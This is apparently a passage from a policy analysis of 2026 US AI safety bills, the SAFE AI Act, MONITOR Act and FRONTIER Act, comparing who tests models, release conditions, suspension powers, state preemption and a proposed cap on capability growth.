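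There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on the company, which has the model, the staff and most of the data. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argues in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that developers should show they have done their homework before a system goes into wide use. But a company can never prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so officials who fear blame could refuse every application. Large companies could also bear the cost of proof more easily than small ones.

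The July FRONTIER Act put the burden of justifying a model's suspension on the government. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary determination, or for 90 days on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Renewal required a fresh finding, and the secretary had to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Expiry dates keep an emergency measure from becoming permanent by neglect. They suit a danger that investigators can resolve within weeks, such as a stolen model, better than a capability that stays dangerous, for which the secretary would have to make the same case again every three months.

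*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were pending before Congress in early December 2026.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
| Condition for release | Meeting government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards |
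| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it override stronger state laws? | No | No | No |

The MONITOR Act places the burden most clearly on the developer, who cannot release an advanced model without approval. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations had asked the Senate for binding standards set by government and for states' freedom to go further. All three bills give states that freedom, which the July FRONTIER Act did not. A federal floor also makes revision easier, because a state can try a stricter threshold and produce evidence about its costs before Congress acts. However, companies may face several thresholds at once.

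Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The SAFE AI Act has the provision most relevant to test intervals. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. In the formula above, this would cap *g*, so that a margin and testing schedule chosen today would still be adequate next year. Without a cap, a regulator has to guess the growth rate and may learn that the guess was wrong only when a model is already above the danger level. Enforcing the cap would require a capability score that companies cannot easily manipulate, and nobody has one yet.

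Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At 1.25 points a month, scores would rise by 22.5 points in that time, more than the widest margin in the table. Until then, the government would have to rely on the secretary's emergency power to halt a model, which would take effect almost immediately.
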